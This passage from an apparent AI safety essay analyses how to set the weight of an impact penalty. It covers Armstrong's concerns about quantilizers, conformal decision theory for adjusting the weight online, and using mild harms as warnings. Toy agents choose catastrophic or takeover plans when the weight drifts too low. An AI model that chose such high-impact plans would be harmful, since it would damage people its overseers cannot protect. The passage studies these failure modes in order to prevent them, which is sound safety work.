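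If the agent scores its plans explicitly, the designer can check the measured impact of the chosen plan at every step and stop when it jumps, as it does here from 1 to 3. Lindner and colleagues make a similar suggestion, that a high penalty could prompt the system to ask the designer for feedback. This check takes little effort and could catch the groundwater plan. But the designer can't tell from the figure what the extra impact consists of, and two units of publicity would look the same as two units of poisoned water. The figure also excludes whatever the measure leaves out, such as most of the effect of a distant event if the measure discounts the future heavily.

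Naiff and Goel relate the difficulty to eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. If that problem were solved, the designer could ask the agent whether its plan was safe by her standards. Otherwise, she has to rely on her own forecast of the plan's effects, which may be much worse than the agent's.

### How much the designer must know about values

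An impact penalty should spare the designer from writing down everything people value. In *"How conservative" should the partial maximisers be?*, Armstrong doubts that she can choose the right degree of caution without knowing those values. He considers agents that only partly maximise a proxy. One of these, a quantilizer, ranks its plans by proxy utility and picks at random from some top proportion. It behaves like a maximiser if that proportion is tiny and at random if it is the whole list.

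The designer has a fair idea of what happens at these extremes. Between them, the results depend on how true utility changes with the setting, and nobody can work that out without a full definition of true utility. Armstrong imagines one possible world where the setting has to be above a certain value to avoid disaster, and another where it has to be below a smaller value. If the agent could be in either world, no single setting is sure to avoid disaster. He sees the same difficulty with agents that rely on pessimism, whose parameter is even harder to interpret.

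Choosing the weight of an impact penalty can present the same dilemma. Suppose that in one possible world the mildest catastrophe has an impact of 2, so the band runs from 0.3 to 0.7. In another, the useful plan has an impact of 4, so the band runs from 0.05 to 0.175. The bands don't overlap, but a weight of 0.6 causes no catastrophe in either world, because the agent does useful work in the first and nothing in the second. A designer who can accept an idle agent can choose this weight without knowing which world she is in.

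Armstrong's red button example shows when a designer can't accept a penalty weight that is too high. An AI unexpectedly finds a red button connected to nuclear weapons. Whether it should press the button depends on whether the button starts a launch or cancels one. If the button cancels a launch already under way, doing nothing allows a disaster, and a higher penalty weight makes that disaster more likely.

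Armstrong adds that the curve of true utility might have several peaks. For an impact penalty, the partition theorems rule out separate safe bands unless the measure underrates some catastrophes.

With an impact penalty, the designer doesn't need a complete theory of human values, but she still has to make a much smaller set of value judgements, even in the simplest cases. She has to decide how much the task is worth, because a robot on its way to put out a fire should accept more damage than one on its way to fetch coffee. To estimate C, she also has to decide which plans count as catastrophic. The mildest catastrophe is likely to be a borderline case, such as a plan that ruins one industry or one small town, and people disagree most about borderline cases. She can avoid settling the disagreement by treating every doubtful plan as a catastrophe, but this lowers C, which narrows the band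 and may close it.

### Adjusting the weight after each loss

Instead of finding the right weight in advance, a designer could let a rule correct it during use. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, developed such a rule for systems that make repeated decisions from unreliable predictions. After each decision, the system observes a loss between 0 and 1, and changes its level of caution. If a larger λ means more caution, the rule is

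λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − ε)

Here ℓₜ is the loss at step t, ε is the average loss the designer will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustments. (The paper's general notation has the opposite sign, so a larger λ means bolder behavior.) With η at 0.1 and ε at 0.01, a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.099 and a step without loss lowers it by 0.001, so it takes 99 steps without loss to reverse the increase.

The guarantee comes from adding up the updates. After t steps, the average loss equals

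ε + (λₜ₊₁ − λ₁)/(ηt)

so it can stay well above the target only if λ keeps rising. Lekeufack and colleagues prevent this by assuming that the decisions are "eventually safe". This means that there is some level of caution at which the average loss falls to the target or below within a fixed number of steps. Once λ passes that level, it soon stops rising, and the second term shrinks towards zero as t grows. The result doesn't depend on any model of the world, and it holds even if an adversary chooses the events.

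This works well when losses are frequent and small. In one of the paper's simulations, a robot picks items off a conveyor belt, and the rule adjusts the belt's speed so that at most 5% of the robot's grasps fail. Over 1,000 runs, the average failure rate stayed within the limit, and the robot still picked up many items. A dropped item does little damage, and it gives the controller evidence that the belt is too fast.

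Another experiment shows that meeting a safety target on average does not rule out a collision. A simulated robot had to cross a busy area of a university campus, where the pedestrians followed the recorded movements of real people. The rule adjusted the penalty for being close to people to keep the robot's average distance from the nearest person at two metres or more. With the smallest of four adjustment sizes, the average was 3.3 metres, well above the target, but the robot still collided with someone. With the three larger sizes, it avoided collisions. A planner that ignored people also collided, and one that was always very cautious never reached its destination.

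Overman and Bayati apply the same rule to a penalty modelled on AUP and acknowledge that controlling a long-run rate is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes.

The three-plan agent shows why. Suppose λ starts at 0.6, and the rule raises it by 0.099 after a loss and lowers it by 0.001 after a harmless task. The agent does useful work on 567 tasks without a loss, which brings λ down to 0.033, just below the bottom of the band. On the next task, the agent causes the catastrophe. The rule then raises λ to 0.132, too late to prevent the catastrophe. The average loss over the 568 tasks is about 0.18%, far below the 1% target.

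The rule finds the bottom of the band by letting λ fall below it. If the designer set the target to zero, λ would not fall, but it would stay at its starting value until the first loss. She could also start λ so high that it wouldn't reach the bottom of the band while the agent was in use, but she would need to know roughly where the bottom was.

Irreversible harm also conflicts with the assumption of eventual safety. If a takeover causes a loss at every later step, caution afterwards can't lower the average loss, and the theorem doesn't apply. The designer could make it apply by counting the takeover as a single loss, but the takeover would then count as just one error among many.

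Lekeufack and colleagues also describe a version for use before deployment. The designer runs n test cases, perhaps in a simulator, and uses the boldest setting whose average loss is at most ε − (1 − ε)/n. If the real case comes from the same pool as the tests, and bolder settings never reduce the loss, the expected loss in the real case is at most ε. This avoids learning from real failures, but it needs a very large number of tests. Even if no test produces a loss, n must be at least (1 − ε)/ε, so limiting the risk to one in a million takes at least 999,999 tests. Potential catastrophes also have to appear in the tests as often as they would in real use.

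### Milder events as warnings

The adjustment rule would be more useful if the agent did something mildly harmful before it did anything catastrophic. The designer could then count the mild harm as the loss. Suppose the three-plan agent has a fourth plan, with a utility of 0.8 and an impact of 2, that makes more paperclips but breaks some machinery. As λ falls, the agent switches from the useful plan to the machinery-breaking plan at 0.1, and to the catastrophic plan only at 0.025.

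With the same adjustments, λ drifts down from 0.6 to 0.099, and the agent breaks some machinery. The rule raises λ to 0.198, and the agent returns to harmless work. From then on, it breaks machinery about once in every 100 tasks, as the 1% target allows. The value of λ never gets near 0.025, so controlling the rate of minor accidents does prevent the catastrophe in this case.

The partition theorems give some reason to expect warnings to come in this order. As λ falls, the agent moves to higher-impact plans, so if it ever chooses a harmful plan with less impact than the catastrophe, it does so before choosing the catastrophe. But it may never choose such a plan. If the machinery-breaking plan had a utility of 0.72 instead of 0.8, it would lie below the line between the useful plan and the catastrophe on the graph of utility against impact, and the agent would go straight from the useful plan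 to the catastrophe.

The designer must also see the warnings in time. Suppose she notices the broken machinery only once in every 50 tasks on which it occurs. The weight keeps falling until she notices, and it takes about 75 tasks to fall from 0.1 to 0.025. She has about a 22% chance of noticing nothing in that time. Smaller adjustments or a larger distance between the two switching points would give her more time.

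Finally, the mild harm is a reliable warning only if the penalty weight affects it and the catastrophe in the same way. Broken machinery is a fair warning of a catastrophe that the agent avoids only because of the catastrophe's impact. But if the measure barely counts the catastrophe, as with a pandemic under a penalty on power, the agent might choose it even at a weight high enough to prevent any damage to the machines, and the designer would get no warning.
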